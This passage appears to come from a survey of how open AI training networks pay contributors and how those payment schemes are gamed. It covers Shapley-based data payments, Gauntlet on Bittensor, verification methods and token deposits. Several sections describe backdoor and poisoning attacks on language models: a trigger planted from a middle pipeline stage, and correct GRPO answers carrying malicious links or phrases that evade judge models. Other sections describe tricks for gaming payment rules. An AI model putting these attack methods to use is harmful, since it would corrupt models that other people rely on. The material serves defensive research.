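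Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three contributors on data about apartment rents, bank customers and health. It raised the attacker's Shapley payment by 106% to 210%, with the whole gain taken from the other contributors' payments. Leave-one-out payments rose as much as 530-fold, though the honest payment was close to zero. The attack can also make later models worse if the requester uses the scores to choose data. In one test, it reduced the accuracy of a model trained on the two highest-scoring blocks of data from 89.9% to 83.5%.

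Zheng and colleagues' alternative, Truth-Shapley, sets each contributor's pay by comparing groups of contributors who all use their complete datasets. It then divides that pay among the contributor's blocks of data. Contributors who corrupt their data in a comparison they take part in can only lower their pay, and the attack gained nothing in the tests. The guarantee assumes that contributors believe their real data are the best they can offer and don't also want to harm the finished model.

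The remedy for shell companies conflicts with the remedy for overstated data. Lee and colleagues recommend basing payment on a sum over single items, but Zheng and colleagues inflated a payment based on the same kind of sum, taken over blocks of data, by up to 210%. A requester that holds all the data can use such a sum safely because it runs the comparisons itself. In federated learning, it would need Truth-Shapley, which treats each account's dataset as a single unit. That makes shell companies profitable again, so the requester would have to check who its contributors are.

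### Merging copies before paying

Burnat and Davidson's five-step method, the quotient semivalue, groups similar data before calculating anyone's pay. Semivalues are a family of payment rules that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

1. The requester builds an evidence graph, linking any two items that seem to be versions of the same thing. The evidence can include file fingerprints, similarity scores, licence records and timestamps.
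2. Items that are connected, directly or through other items, form a cluster.
3. The requester keeps one representative of each cluster, or keeps every version but limits their combined weight.
4. It calculates a Shapley or similar value for each cluster, as if the clusters were the contributors.
5. It divides each cluster's pay among the accounts that supplied it.

Burnat and Davidson prove that a contributor gains nothing from extra accounts under two conditions. The manipulation must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the last step must give a person the same share however many accounts they use. An equal split between accounts can fail the second condition. If Ana and Ben share a cluster and Ben opens two more accounts, his share of its pay rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Dividing the pay according to the number of distinct items each account supplied works better, if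 the requester has a fixed rule for who owns an item that several accounts submit.

The method was tested on artificial data from eight contributors with 60 examples each. The table shows the manipulation gain, which is a cheating contributor's total pay divided by what that contributor would have earned honestly.

| Manipulation | Shapley by account | Raw Banzhaf by account | Quotient Shapley, using similarity | Quotient Shapley, owners known |
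|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split into three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Merging copies removed the entire benefit of copying, but similarity evidence did not reduce the gain from clean splits, in which each account holds different examples. The formula for splitting predicts a gain of 2.4 with eight contributors and three accounts, but the measured gain was 1.60 because the model could still learn something when part of the data was missing.

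Burnat and Davidson then tested real images and news articles, with four contributors holding 50 examples each. Near-copies raised a cheat's Shapley pay by 72% for text but only 7% for images, so the image test had little to correct. The quotient method reduced both gains to zero when it was given the owner of each item. When it relied on similarity scores instead, the result depended on the threshold for treating two items as copies. Any tested threshold of 0.90 or more worked for images. For text, 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 the method missed the near-copies and the cheat earned up to 78% extra.

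A requester therefore has to set the threshold separately for each kind of data. Burnat and Davidson developed a way to predict a suitable range from the data before paying anyone, and it worked on a set of images they had not used to design it. They made their near-copies by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each example, which is much simpler than rewriting an article with a chatbot, so the text result may not apply to real paraphrases.

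### Honest contributors with similar data

A low threshold catches more copies but also merges honest people who happen to have similar data. Suppose a model needs the data of ten contributors, who earn 10% each. If the requester puts two of them in the same cluster by mistake, it pays nine clusters 11.1% each. The two who share a cluster then get 5.6% each, while the other eight get 11.1% each.

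False merges can even help the cheat. Burnat and Davidson added false links between different contributors' data and divided each cluster's pay equally between accounts. When they added 40% of the possible false links, the gain from near-copies rose to 2.46, compared with 1.71 with no defence. Missing 40% of the true links raised it to only 1.13. With 20% of the possible false links, dividing the pay by distinct items instead of equally reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

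The method can also put three people in one cluster when the first person's article resembles the second's and the second's resembles the third's, even if the first and third have little in common. Burnat and Davidson advise requesters not to use similarity scores if no threshold separates copies from honest resemblance. Requesters can instead use better records of where the data came from, or go back to paying by account.

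### Clean splits and identity checks

If a contributor divides their data between accounts without duplicating any of it, the requester can't detect the split by comparing the data, because separate people could have submitted the same files. Records of where each example came from don't help if every example has a different source. The requester needs evidence about who owns the accounts, such as identity documents, links between accounts, patterns of behaviour or licence records.

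It needs no such evidence if it values the data item by item, as Lee and colleagues propose. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two methods by merging copies first, calculating the Shapley value of each remaining cluster, and adding up the values of each contributor's clusters. The total then stays the same if the contributor moves those clusters between accounts. But contributors can still earn money from copies that escape detection, and clusters with several owners need a rule for sharing the pay.

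The requester can also make each account expensive. Suppose ten contributors share $1,000 equally for a model that needs all their data. A second account would raise Ben's pay from $100 to $182, and each further account would add less. If each extra account cost him $50, he would do best with four accounts in total, which would leave him $158 after costs. To stop him from splitting at all, the requester would have to raise the cost above $82. If honest contributors faced the same cost for their only account, they would keep less than $18 of their $100.

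A cheat's cost also depends on how easily they can get around the check. Someone who buys a verified account on the black market pays the seller's price, no matter how thorough the original check was. Stricter checks may raise that price, but they also require honest people to give up more privacy.

According to Burnat and Davidson, John Douceur argued in 2002 that networks cannot prevent false identities without a trusted authority or a scarce resource. Open training networks have no such authority, so they have to make duplicate machines unprofitable.

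### Fair pay for a damaged model

Copies that earn nothing can still change the model. Burnat and Davidson used one representative per cluster to calculate payments, but they didn't train a final model to test whether this protected it. If the requester trains on the original submissions, ten copies of an article still count ten times. Someone who wants the model to repeat a false claim may not care that nine of the copies earned nothing. To prevent this, the requester has to train on only the representatives too, or give each cluster a fixed weight in training.

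Payment by contribution discourages some bad data. In Burnat and Davidson's tests, a contributor who falsified some labels earned 57% of what they would have earned honestly, whether or not the requester merged copies. But the requester can only deduct pay for damage that its test detects, so a contributor who plants a backdoor may lose no pay if the trigger never appears in the test.

### Overstating the cost of data

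Contributors may also lie about what their data cost them to supply, including the privacy they give up. Suppose a buyer uses sellers' reported costs to decide how much data to take from each, then pays them by leave-one-out or Shapley value. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that sellers can gain by misreporting their costs under either method. In the paper's simulated market with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under the Shapley value.

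When a seller overstates its cost, the requester takes less of its data and may take more from others. Leave-one-out bases the seller's pay on the quality of the resulting model, including any improvement from the other sellers' extra data, but doesn't deduct the cost of that extra data. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule does deduct it, so sellers do best by reporting their costs honestly.

Fan and colleagues also adapt a payment rule that Roger Myerson published in 1981. If a seller reports a cost of r per unit and the requester takes q(r) units at that cost, the seller receives

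r × q(r) + ∫ q(u) du

where the integral runs from r upwards. The first term covers the reported cost, and the second is a bonus that shrinks as the reported cost rises. Suppose the requester takes 10 − r units, and none if r is 10 or more. A seller whose true cost is $5 and who reports it honestly supplies five units, receives $37.50 and makes a profit of $12.50. Reporting either $3 or $7 would cut the profit to $10.50.

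Fan and colleagues prove that the payment is the smallest that makes honesty the best strategy without causing any seller to lose money. It equals the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment if the requester can choose any combination of quantities that maximises the total benefit.

Both rules assume that everyone knows how much a better model is worth to the requester, but Fan and colleagues point out that requesters usually keep this private. They prove that no rule can then guarantee the best use of the data together with honest reports from both sides, willing participation and no need for a subsidy. If the requester insists on the last three, the market can fall arbitrarily far short of the best use. In their proof, a seller that can supply exactly the data a buyer needs, at no cost to itself, may still make no sale.

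## How do open networks pay strangers for training work, and how is that gamed?

Because anyone can join an open training network, it has to judge participants by what they upload. It can't rely on interviews, contracts or the threat of a lost career. The best-documented example is Gauntlet, a payment system that Lidin and colleagues built for pretraining on Bittensor. It pays participants in tokens according to how much their pseudo-gradients seem to improve the shared model.

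### How Gauntlet sets pay

Participants upload their pseudo-gradients during a short window at the end of each training round, and a validator then scores them.

The validator starts with quick checks on many participants. It penalises anyone who missed the window, uploaded nothing or used the wrong format. It also checks that each participant is training the current version of the model. Each participant sends two values from every block of parameters, and the validator compares them with its own copy. Because each round moves a parameter up or down by the same fixed amount, the average gap shows roughly how many rounds out of step the participant is. A gap of more than three rounds is a failure. Every failure cuts the participant's score by a quarter, so someone who fails five times in a row keeps 24% of it.

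The slower check is the loss score, which measures how much the model's error on randomly chosen text falls when the validator applies a participant's pseudo-gradient. In the 2025 run, validators could compare only five participants per round. The scores vary a lot between rounds, so Gauntlet feeds only their order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that can rank participants who have rarely or never been compared directly.

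Gauntlet also has a test for people who copy another participant's upload or post the same one from several accounts. It measures the improvement twice, once on the text it assigned to that participant and once on random text. Someone who trained on the assigned text should usually improve the model more on that text than on random text. A copier should do so only about half the time. The validator records +1 or −1 for each comparison and keeps a running average:

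new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If an honest participant passes 90% of comparisons, their average settles near 0.8, while a copier's settles near 0. Gauntlet multiplies this average by the OpenSkill rating. If both have a rating of 30, the honest participant scores 24 and the copier about 0, however good the copied work was.

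Finally, the validator converts the scores into shares of the round's tokens:

share = (score − lowest score)² / Σ (score − lowest score)²

where the sum runs over all participants. The square is meant to stop people from dividing their computers between accounts. Suppose someone owns ten GPUs, the chips that do the training. Used together, they put one participant 10 points above the lowest score. Used separately, they put ten participants 1 point above it. If everyone else's squared leads add up to 900, the single strong participant earns 100/1,000, or 10% of the tokens. The ten weak ones earn 10/910 between them, or 1.1%. Without the square, the two arrangements would pay the same.

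This works only if scores rise fast enough with computing power. In the example, ten GPUs must produce a lead at least √10 (about 3.2) times as large as one GPU's. If they only triple it, the strong participant earns 9/909, slightly less than the ten weak ones together. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a participant who processed twice as much text earned a clearly higher rating, but whether the rule works depends on how much higher.

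In the 2025 run, Gauntlet built each model update from only the 15 highest scorers' work, weighted equally, but the payment formula still gave the other participants tokens. The network was in effect paying for reserves who could step in when a top participant became unreliable.

### Weaknesses in the scoring

Lidin and colleagues admit that a participant may do harm that the scoring doesn't detect, and that a bad contribution can enter the model before its sender's score falls. Rescaling limits the damage from an oversized upload, but a normal-sized upload can still push the model the wrong way.

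The copying test also has gaps. It records which text improved more, but not by how much. Someone could copy another participant's pseudo-gradient, train it a little further on their own assigned text, and pass. An operator with two accounts could train on both accounts' assigned text and upload nearly the same result from each. Both accounts should pass, and under the squared rule they would earn almost twice as much as one account making the same upload. A validator that compared uploads directly could catch exact duplicates, but small changes would disguise them.

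The payment formula may reward someone for opening a useless account. Suppose three participants score 10, 14 and 20. Their leads over the lowest score are 0, 4 and 10, so they earn 0%, 14% and 86% of the tokens. If the weakest participant registers a second account that scores 0, the leads become 10, 14 and 20, and the shares 14%, 28% and 57%. The weakest participant now earns 14% instead of nothing, without doing better work. These tricks follow from the published rules and are not reported cases. With more participants, the gain would be smaller, and the cost of registering might exceed it.

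### What Gauntlet has trained

The 2025 run trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues compared it with a model they trained conventionally, simulating 15 participants who each processed the default 400,000 tokens per round. The two models scored almost the same, with both getting 51.0 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. On two other tests, the open model scored 71.4 and 59.2, while the conventional one scored 71.9 and 58.9.

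During the first half of the run, the open model's loss fell faster than the conventional model's. Lidin and colleagues think the payments encouraged participants to process more text or to tune their settings for a quick improvement. The payments were meant to encourage processing more text. Tuning for a quick improvement is closer to gaming, because Gauntlet pays for the fall in loss in each round, even if a different setting would have produced a better final model. The results can't separate the two explanations because nobody could measure how much text each participant used, and the total for the run is only an estimate of 100 to 200 billion tokens.

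Covenant-72B, which finished training in 2026, was a much larger test. Covenant AI, which has since left Bittensor, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens using an adapted version of Gauntlet. At least 70 different participants contributed. On average, 24.4 were active in a round and Gauntlet used the work of 16.9, out of a maximum of 20. The organisers deliberately kept more participants active than they needed, so the difference doesn't measure cheating. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so these were not hobbyists.

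Paying strangers also meant that the organisers couldn't fix the size of their workforce. When fewer people took part than the schedule required, the organisers had to hold the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, constant for 13,500 steps so that the run could last longer.

Lidin and colleagues report that the finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. LLaMA-2-70B did better on five of the seven tests, including HellaSwag, where it scored 84.3 to the other model's 80.6. The models also differed in their data and training methods, so we can't tell from the scores how much using strangers' computers affected the results. Still, the open run produced a model that was competent by the standards of 2023, when Meta released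 LLaMA-2.

### Benchmark scores and hidden poisoning

Good benchmark scores are evidence against crude sabotage. If many participants had uploaded noise, or a few had repeatedly pushed the model in the wrong direction, it would probably have done badly on most tests. The scores provide almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor, because a benchmark is very unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger.

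Gauntlet's own tests could also miss poisoned data. The validator measures loss on small samples of ordinary text, and participants can train on more data than it assigns them. A participant could train properly on the assigned text, add some poisoned documents, and upload a pseudo-gradient that passes every check. The evaluations published for Covenant-72B are standard benchmarks, which can't show whether anyone did this.

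Experiments on other kinds of shared training show that one participant can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose layers were divided into stages on different computers. The attacker controlled one middle stage, but not the training data or the rest of the model. Adding the trigger word to a request lowered the share of acceptable answers from 80% to 6%, so a test without the trigger would have shown only the 80%. The attack still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training.

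Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied organisations that fine-tune a shared model by exchanging adapters, small sets of extra parameters, with their neighbours. One malicious organisation could make its neighbours' models refuse any request that contained a trigger, although the neighbours had never seen a poisoned example. The attack worked 48% to 63% of the time on average. With their defence, CHORUS, each organisation compares an incoming adapter's behaviour with its own adapter's before combining the two. This cut the success rate to 2.2% or less, and the organisations did not need to know the trigger.

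CHORUS works because each organisation has its own trusted adapter. In Covenant-72B, all participants started each round from the same shared model, so a backdoor already in that model would also be in anything they compared it with. Neither experiment reproduces Covenant-72B's set-up, where each participant trained a full copy of the model and Gauntlet averaged about 17 contributions. It is still unknown how easily a backdoor would survive that averaging.

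### Correct answers with unwanted content

Reinforcement learning is easier to share over the internet than pretraining, because participants can exchange written answers instead of large files of numbers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that participants can poison the model by supplying correct answers that contain something harmful, even when a program checks every mathematics or coding answer.

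The attack exploits a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the system collects a group of answers and gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. It then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and applies that one number to every token in the answer. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

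Suppose a group has 12 answers, six of them correct. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. Three of the correct answers come from an attacker, who has put the same irrelevant phrase in each. Training makes the phrase more likely along with the reasoning around it. No wrong answer contains the phrase, so no negative advantage offsets the increase.

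In most of the experiments, four participants each trained a copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and one of them was malicious, so the attacker supplied 25% of the answers. The table shows what the honest participants' models learned within 100 training steps and how two defences performed.

| Unwanted content | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers by step 40 | Stopped it | Stopped it |
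| A false sum | About 90% success | Failed | Spread until about step 50, then faded |
| A link to the attacker's software in program code | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needless length | Answers more than twice as long | Failed | Failed |

The link to outside software is the most worrying of these because the attacker can add harmful code to that software after people have started using the model, even if the program that relies on it worked perfectly during training.

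The attacks also succeeded on models with three billion parameters. Keeping the correct answers secret didn't help, because the attackers could solve each problem several times and assume that the most common answer was right.

The attacker's share of the answers matters less if participants choose their own problems. An attack with a very small share of the answers failed when everyone answered the same problems. But when participants chose different problems and supplied all the answers to each one, the false-sum attack worked almost as well with fewer attackers, because no honest answers competed with theirs. That attack also required the attacker to pick problems where the false sum would come up naturally, which a network can prevent by assigning the problems itself.

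The token check tests whether the current model could plausibly have written an answer, rejecting it if any token falls outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. The check takes little compute, but it works only if all participants use the same model. A sum with a wrong digit can pass because a small model already gives that digit some probability. Long answers pass because the attacker generates many answers with the model itself and submits the longest correct one.

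In the judge defence, another language model checks each answer for correctness and malicious content. If an answer fails this check, its reward becomes 0. Blagoev and colleagues tested several judges on poisoned answers and on correct solutions from a public set of mathematics problems.

| Judge | False sums accepted | Irrelevant phrases accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, reasoning first | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
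| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, reasoning first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, reasoning first | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

Blagoev and colleagues used the first judge in the table as their defence. It caught nearly all the poisoned answers but also rejected a quarter of the honest ones. The largest judge rejected far fewer honest answers but let through more than a third of the irrelevant phrases. The researchers suspect that larger models focus on the mathematics and ignore the text around it.

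In a network that pays for accepted answers, those mistakes would cost honest people money. Suppose 100 correct solutions arrive and 25 of them are poisoned with the phrase. The 14-billion-parameter judge would reject about 24 poisoned solutions and 19 honest ones. If only one of the 100 were poisoned, the judge would reject that one and about 25 honest ones. The model would also be trained as if the correct reasoning in the rejected solutions were wrong.

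These tests may overstate how well the defences work, since none of the attackers tried to get around them. An attacker could, for example, write an answer designed to persuade the judge. Blagoev and colleagues knew of no network that was then paying people for this kind of training.

### Checking that an answer came from the right model

Most participants in shared reinforcement learning would have simpler ways to cheat than poisoning. They could use a smaller model than the requester specified, cut answers short to save computing time, or answer only easy problems. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of checks against this. Participants on the open internet generated answers for training a 32-billion-parameter model, while the company Prime Intellect did the training on its own trusted cluster. The participants did about 4.5 times as much computation as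 the cluster.

The main check, TOPLOC, has the participant's computer record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity every 32 tokens as it generates an answer, which slows generation by about 1%. A validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. A model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished answer all at once, so checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating. In tests reported in *TOPLOC* (2025), the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

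A cheat could have a small model write the answer and then run the large model over it to produce a valid fingerprint. To catch this, the validator checks how likely the large model was to choose each token in the answer. If a small model wrote the answer, unusually many tokens will have probabilities near zero. To catch answers that were cut short, the validator rejects any that end before the maximum length unless the model gave at least a 10% probability to ending there. Participants can't choose easy problems, because a formula assigns problems based on the participant's address, the training step and the number of batches already submitted.

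These checks prove that the right model could have produced the answer to the right problem, but not that the participant submitted the first answer it produced. Someone who generated 80 answers and sent only the longest correct one would presumably pass, which is how Blagoev and colleagues made their models long-winded. INTELLECT-2 had some protection against this because its reward included a target length. Each token above or below the target reduced the reward by 0.0003 points, so an answer 1,000 tokens too long lost 0.3 of the 1 point for being correct. A short inserted phrase might also pass, because a few unlikely tokens barely change the pattern across an answer of several thousand. Adding the stricter token check would help catch such phrases.

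The validators check only a random sample of the work, which deters repeated cheating far better than it prevents a single attack. If they check 10% of batches and recognise every bad one they check, someone who fakes 20 batches has a 12% chance of escaping, while someone who submits one poisoned batch has a 90% chance. A participant who is caught loses tokens and its place in the network, but a saboteur may accept those losses.

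### Repeating part of the work

When participants train the model, a validator can repeat some of their calculations. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bittensor project that divides a model's layers among participants, so nobody needs a computer large enough for the whole model. An earlier version of the project used winner-takes-all payments, which encouraged people to hoard good models.

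In IOTA, a validator picks a participant, reruns part of its training and measures how similar the results are to the participant's own. Participants don't know when they are being checked, so they can't be honest only then. If the results match, the participant earns a fixed amount for each batch it processed, and this credit expires after a set time.

A match proves that the participant did approximately the assigned calculation. The validator has to allow small differences, and a careful attacker might hide changes within that allowance. Repeating the calculation also can't show that the training text was harmless, since a poisoned document gives both sides the same result. Participants can't look for better methods, because anything other than the prescribed calculation looks like cheating. Gauntlet instead pays participants for improving the model and lets them decide how to do it.

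IOTA also checks the stage when participants combine their work. It divides the parameters into sections and assigns each section to a different pair of participants, who both calculate its average. With 50 participants there are 1,225 pairs, so each participant's arithmetic is compared with that of 49 others. In a simulation with ten deceptive participants, all ten stood out. The check does not cover the training that comes before the averaging.

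Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, a method that assigns credit by sending batches along random routes through the network and recording the loss for each route. Participants who do bad work should appear on routes with high losses. CLASP has little evidence behind it so far. The test was a toy model with 25 participants that assumed a malicious one would raise the loss by 10%. Quinque and colleagues left CLASP out of the first release.

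Repeating all the work would catch more cheating, but it would use half the network's computers. Random checks can come too late. When a model's layers are on different machines, one participant's bad output passes straight to the next, and some attacks ruin training within a few steps. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) propose checking everything that passes between stages without repeating any of the work. Trusted machines keep a running average of the normal signals and flag participants whose outputs are too far from it. The system bans a participant immediately for an extreme deviation or after five milder ones, but every 100 clean steps in a row cancel one milder deviation.

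The method worked in training runs with up to 176 participants and models of up to four billion parameters. It needs an initial period with only honest participants, and more than half of the participants at each stage must remain honest. It catches strong attacks more reliably than weak ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this acceptable because weak attacks hardly raise the loss. That is reasonable for sabotage but less reassuring for backdoors, since a good backdoor is also designed not to raise the loss.

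### A recorded proof of training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the person who trains the model. During training, a program records fingerprints of the data, the parameters and the other stored values before and after every step. It signs the records and links them in a chain, so that altering one record breaks the later ones. It also replays a random sample of about 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. A verifier can then examine the finished record without repeating the run.

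Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly so that researchers could trust one another's results, but a requester could also use it to check a contractor or a paid participant. The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% when they trained a two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. In separate tests, it detected added, missing and substituted data almost every time the amount was large enough to poison a model.

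Those tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to find. If a cheat alters k steps and the program replays 1% of steps, the chance that it replays none of the altered ones is 0.99^k, which is about 8% for 250 altered steps and 99% for one. An attacker who could fit all the poison into a few steps would be much more likely to escape, although the poison might also be less effective. The program could replay more steps, but that would take more compute.

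The guarantee also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or change it. This is a substantial assumption, because a paid participant has a financial reason to break the disguise. They also describe a stronger version based on cryptographic proofs, but use the disguised program because it is faster.

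Even a perfect record proves only which data the trainer used. If a participant declares a dataset that contains 250 poisoned documents, the record will be valid, but the model may still have a backdoor. People can use the record afterwards to search for the documents and find out who supplied them, which they can't do with Gauntlet's loss scores.

### Screening participants on entry

A network can also be open to everyone who passes an entry check. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

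A central service called the Authorizer can check which account owns an applicant's computer, whether the computer is running an unmodified copy of the software, whether the computer and its connection are fast enough, and whether other participants can reach it. The Authorizer then issues a signed pass that soon expires. Participants check one another's passes directly, so someone can't bypass the Authorizer by connecting straight to an honest machine. If an account misbehaves, the operator can refuse to renew its pass.

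The pass proves that the machine met the requirements when it applied. After that, the operator can't log in to the machine or confirm directly that it is doing its work. The operator relies on the figures that participants report and on the messages they leave for one another. It can use a signature to check that a report came from a participant entitled to make it, but the signature doesn't show that the contents are true. The machine's owner controls the computer, so they could also modify its software after joining. Barring an account does little to stop someone who can open or buy another, as Scale AI found with banned contributors.

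Pluralis, the company that ran the project, therefore kept the first and last stages of the model on its own machines and did all the averaging there, while contributors worked only on the middle stages. This prevented an unreliable contributor from interrupting the averaging and kept strangers away from the stage that calculates the loss. But Ersoy and colleagues' attacker planted a backdoor from a middle stage. Their experiment shows that keeping the first and last stages on trusted machines isn't enough to rule out a backdoor, although it tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so the same attack might not have worked on Pluralis-8B.

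## Does a stake in the model make contributors honest?

Open networks usually pay in tokens instead of cash, partly in the hope that people who own a piece of something will look after it. A stake can serve as a reward, a deposit or voting power, and each use has different arguments for it and can go wrong in different ways.

### A share of the value

The first argument for sharing a model's value with the people who supply its data is fairness. In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl, Jaron Lanier and colleagues argued that technology companies treat data as a by-product of free services, although producing it is labour that AI can't do without. They wanted people to be paid for their data and to form unions to bargain over the price. The members of a data cooperative own the organisation that pools their data, so they decide together who may use it and how to divide the income.

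Supporters also expect better data. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) proposes that a community choose what a model should be good at, supply the data, and divide the gain according to the quality of each party's data. A better model would then bring larger rewards, which would pay for further improvement. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) argues that pay based on the value of data prevents exploitation and guarantees a lasting supply of good data. Pay can't guarantee that supply, but underpaid people do leave. These arguments mostly support paying each person for their own contribution, as Shapley payments try to do, which is a much stronger incentive than a share of the whole model.

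Suppose 10,000 people own equal shares of a model worth $100 million. If one of them does careful work on a task and adds $2,000 to the model's value, their own share rises by $0.20. In the earlier example, careful work cost a contributor $6.75 more per task than pasting in a chatbot's answer. To recover that from the share alone, the contributor would have to own about 0.34% of the model, so there could be at most 296 equal owners.

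If all 10,000 contributors did the careful work, each would gain $2,000, but anyone who did nothing while the others worked would still gain $1,999.80. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when a team divides everything it produces among its members, at least some of them will generally have too little reason to work, even if the shares are unequal.

Sabotage is just as cheap for the saboteur. Destroying 1% of the model's value costs the owners $1 million in total but costs the saboteur only $100, which a competitor could cover with a very small bribe.

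People may still work harder for something they partly own. In 2016 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined studies covering about 57,000 firms and found that those with employee ownership performed slightly better, with a correlation of 0.04. But employees can see who is slacking and have to face one another the next day, which isn't true of anonymous strangers on a training network.

Someone who holds a network's token has even less at stake in any one model. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor's token, TAO, had a total market value of about $3.4 billion in March 2026, and the network had 128 active projects, called subnets. If sabotage destroyed $1 million of value on one subnet and TAO's total value fell by the same amount, someone with $10,000 of TAO would lose about $3.

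### Selling out and betting against the model

A saboteur loses the $100 only if they still own their share when the damage is discovered. Someone who plants a backdoor can sell their share the next day for the full $10,000, because buyers don't know about the backdoor yet.

A saboteur can also bet that the token's price will fall. In a short sale, a trader borrows tokens, sells them, and later buys them back to return them, profiting if the price has dropped. Suppose the saboteur keeps the $10,000 share and sells $50,000 of borrowed tokens. A 1% fall costs them $100 on the share and earns them $500 on the bet, for a net gain of $400. A 15% fall would earn them a net $6,000. Anyone whose bet is larger than their holding wants the price to fall, even though the network's records list them as an owner. The motive is realistic, since at least one bettor has already claimed to have rigged votes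 on a leaderboard for profit.

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to a model's quality. When Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor, TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours, although the model Covenant-72B was as good as before. The token had tied the company to the network only as long as the company chose to hold it. After the announcement, Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO for about $10.2 million, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*, from the crypto news site Yellow.

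A network can forbid contributors from selling their tokens. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system that pays verified participants in tokens they can't transfer. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, co-founder Jacob Steeves announced a milder rule for subnet owners. Ownership would depend on how long they had committed to lock up their tokens, and investors would see well in advance if an owner had unlocked them.

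Stopping contributors from selling their tokens for a set period protects the model only if the period lasts until any damage is discovered, which for a backdoor could take years. The delay also makes the reward less useful, because participants in a training run need ordinary money to pay for chips and electricity. Those who can afford to wait are mostly companies and people with savings.

### How large a deposit has to be

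With a deposit, the contributor puts down money or tokens, and the requester takes some or all of them if a check finds cheating. This incentive doesn't depend on the model's value. Supporters see deposits as a substitute for the employment contracts and credentials that open networks lack. Sapien's *Proof of Quality*, which describes a platform for data work, calls the deposit a performance guarantee. Contributors lock up tokens before they take on complex tasks, and the size and duration of the deposit determine which tasks they can take.

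Let s be what a contributor gains by cheating, q the chance that a check catches them, w the payment they lose if caught, and D the deposit. Cheating doesn't pay if q × (w + D) is greater than s, which means

D > s/q − w

For the $10 task, where cheating saves $6.75, a requester that catches one cheat in ten needs a deposit of more than $57.50. If it catches half of them, $3.50 is enough, and if it catches more than about two thirds, the threat of withholding the $10 is enough by itself. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, which develops the network, suggests a similar rule for catching collusion, in which the penalty for failing a hidden test that appears with probability p should be of the order of 1/p.

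*OVIG* (2026) applies the idea to people who train a model for someone else. The model's owner puts the payment in escrow, the trainer puts down a deposit, and a committee checks a random sample of the training. If any sampled part fails, the trainer loses the payment and at least enough of the deposit to cover the committee's fee, though deterring cheating may require a much larger penalty.

The formula requires impractically large deposits to deter sabotage. If someone offers a contributor $10,000 to plant a backdoor and the requester has a 1% chance of catching it, the deposit has to be about $1 million.

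Even ordinary deposits add up, because the requester has to keep each one until it has checked the work. At $57.50 per task, a contributor with 100 tasks awaiting review would have $5,750 tied up. That is more than nine weeks' full-time pay at $15 an hour, the median wage in the Communications Workers of America's survey. The deposit must be larger still if a contributor can lose only part of it. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes taking 30% of a participant's stake for an invalid proof, 20% for favouring certain contributors when combining their work, and 10% for preventing a round from finishing. At 30%, a contributor would have to stake $192 to risk losing $57.50.

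Mistakes by the checker make deposits costly for honest people too. If the checker wrongly fails a share f of honest work, the condition becomes

(q − f) × (w + D) > s

Suppose the requester catches 10% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of honest workers. The deposit then has to exceed $125, and an honest worker loses an average of $6.75 per task to false accusations. That is more than the $2.50 profit they would otherwise make, so they would do better to quit. If the requester wrongly accuses only 1% of honest workers, the required deposit falls to $65 and the average loss to $0.75. Reducing false accusations therefore matters as much as catching more cheats.

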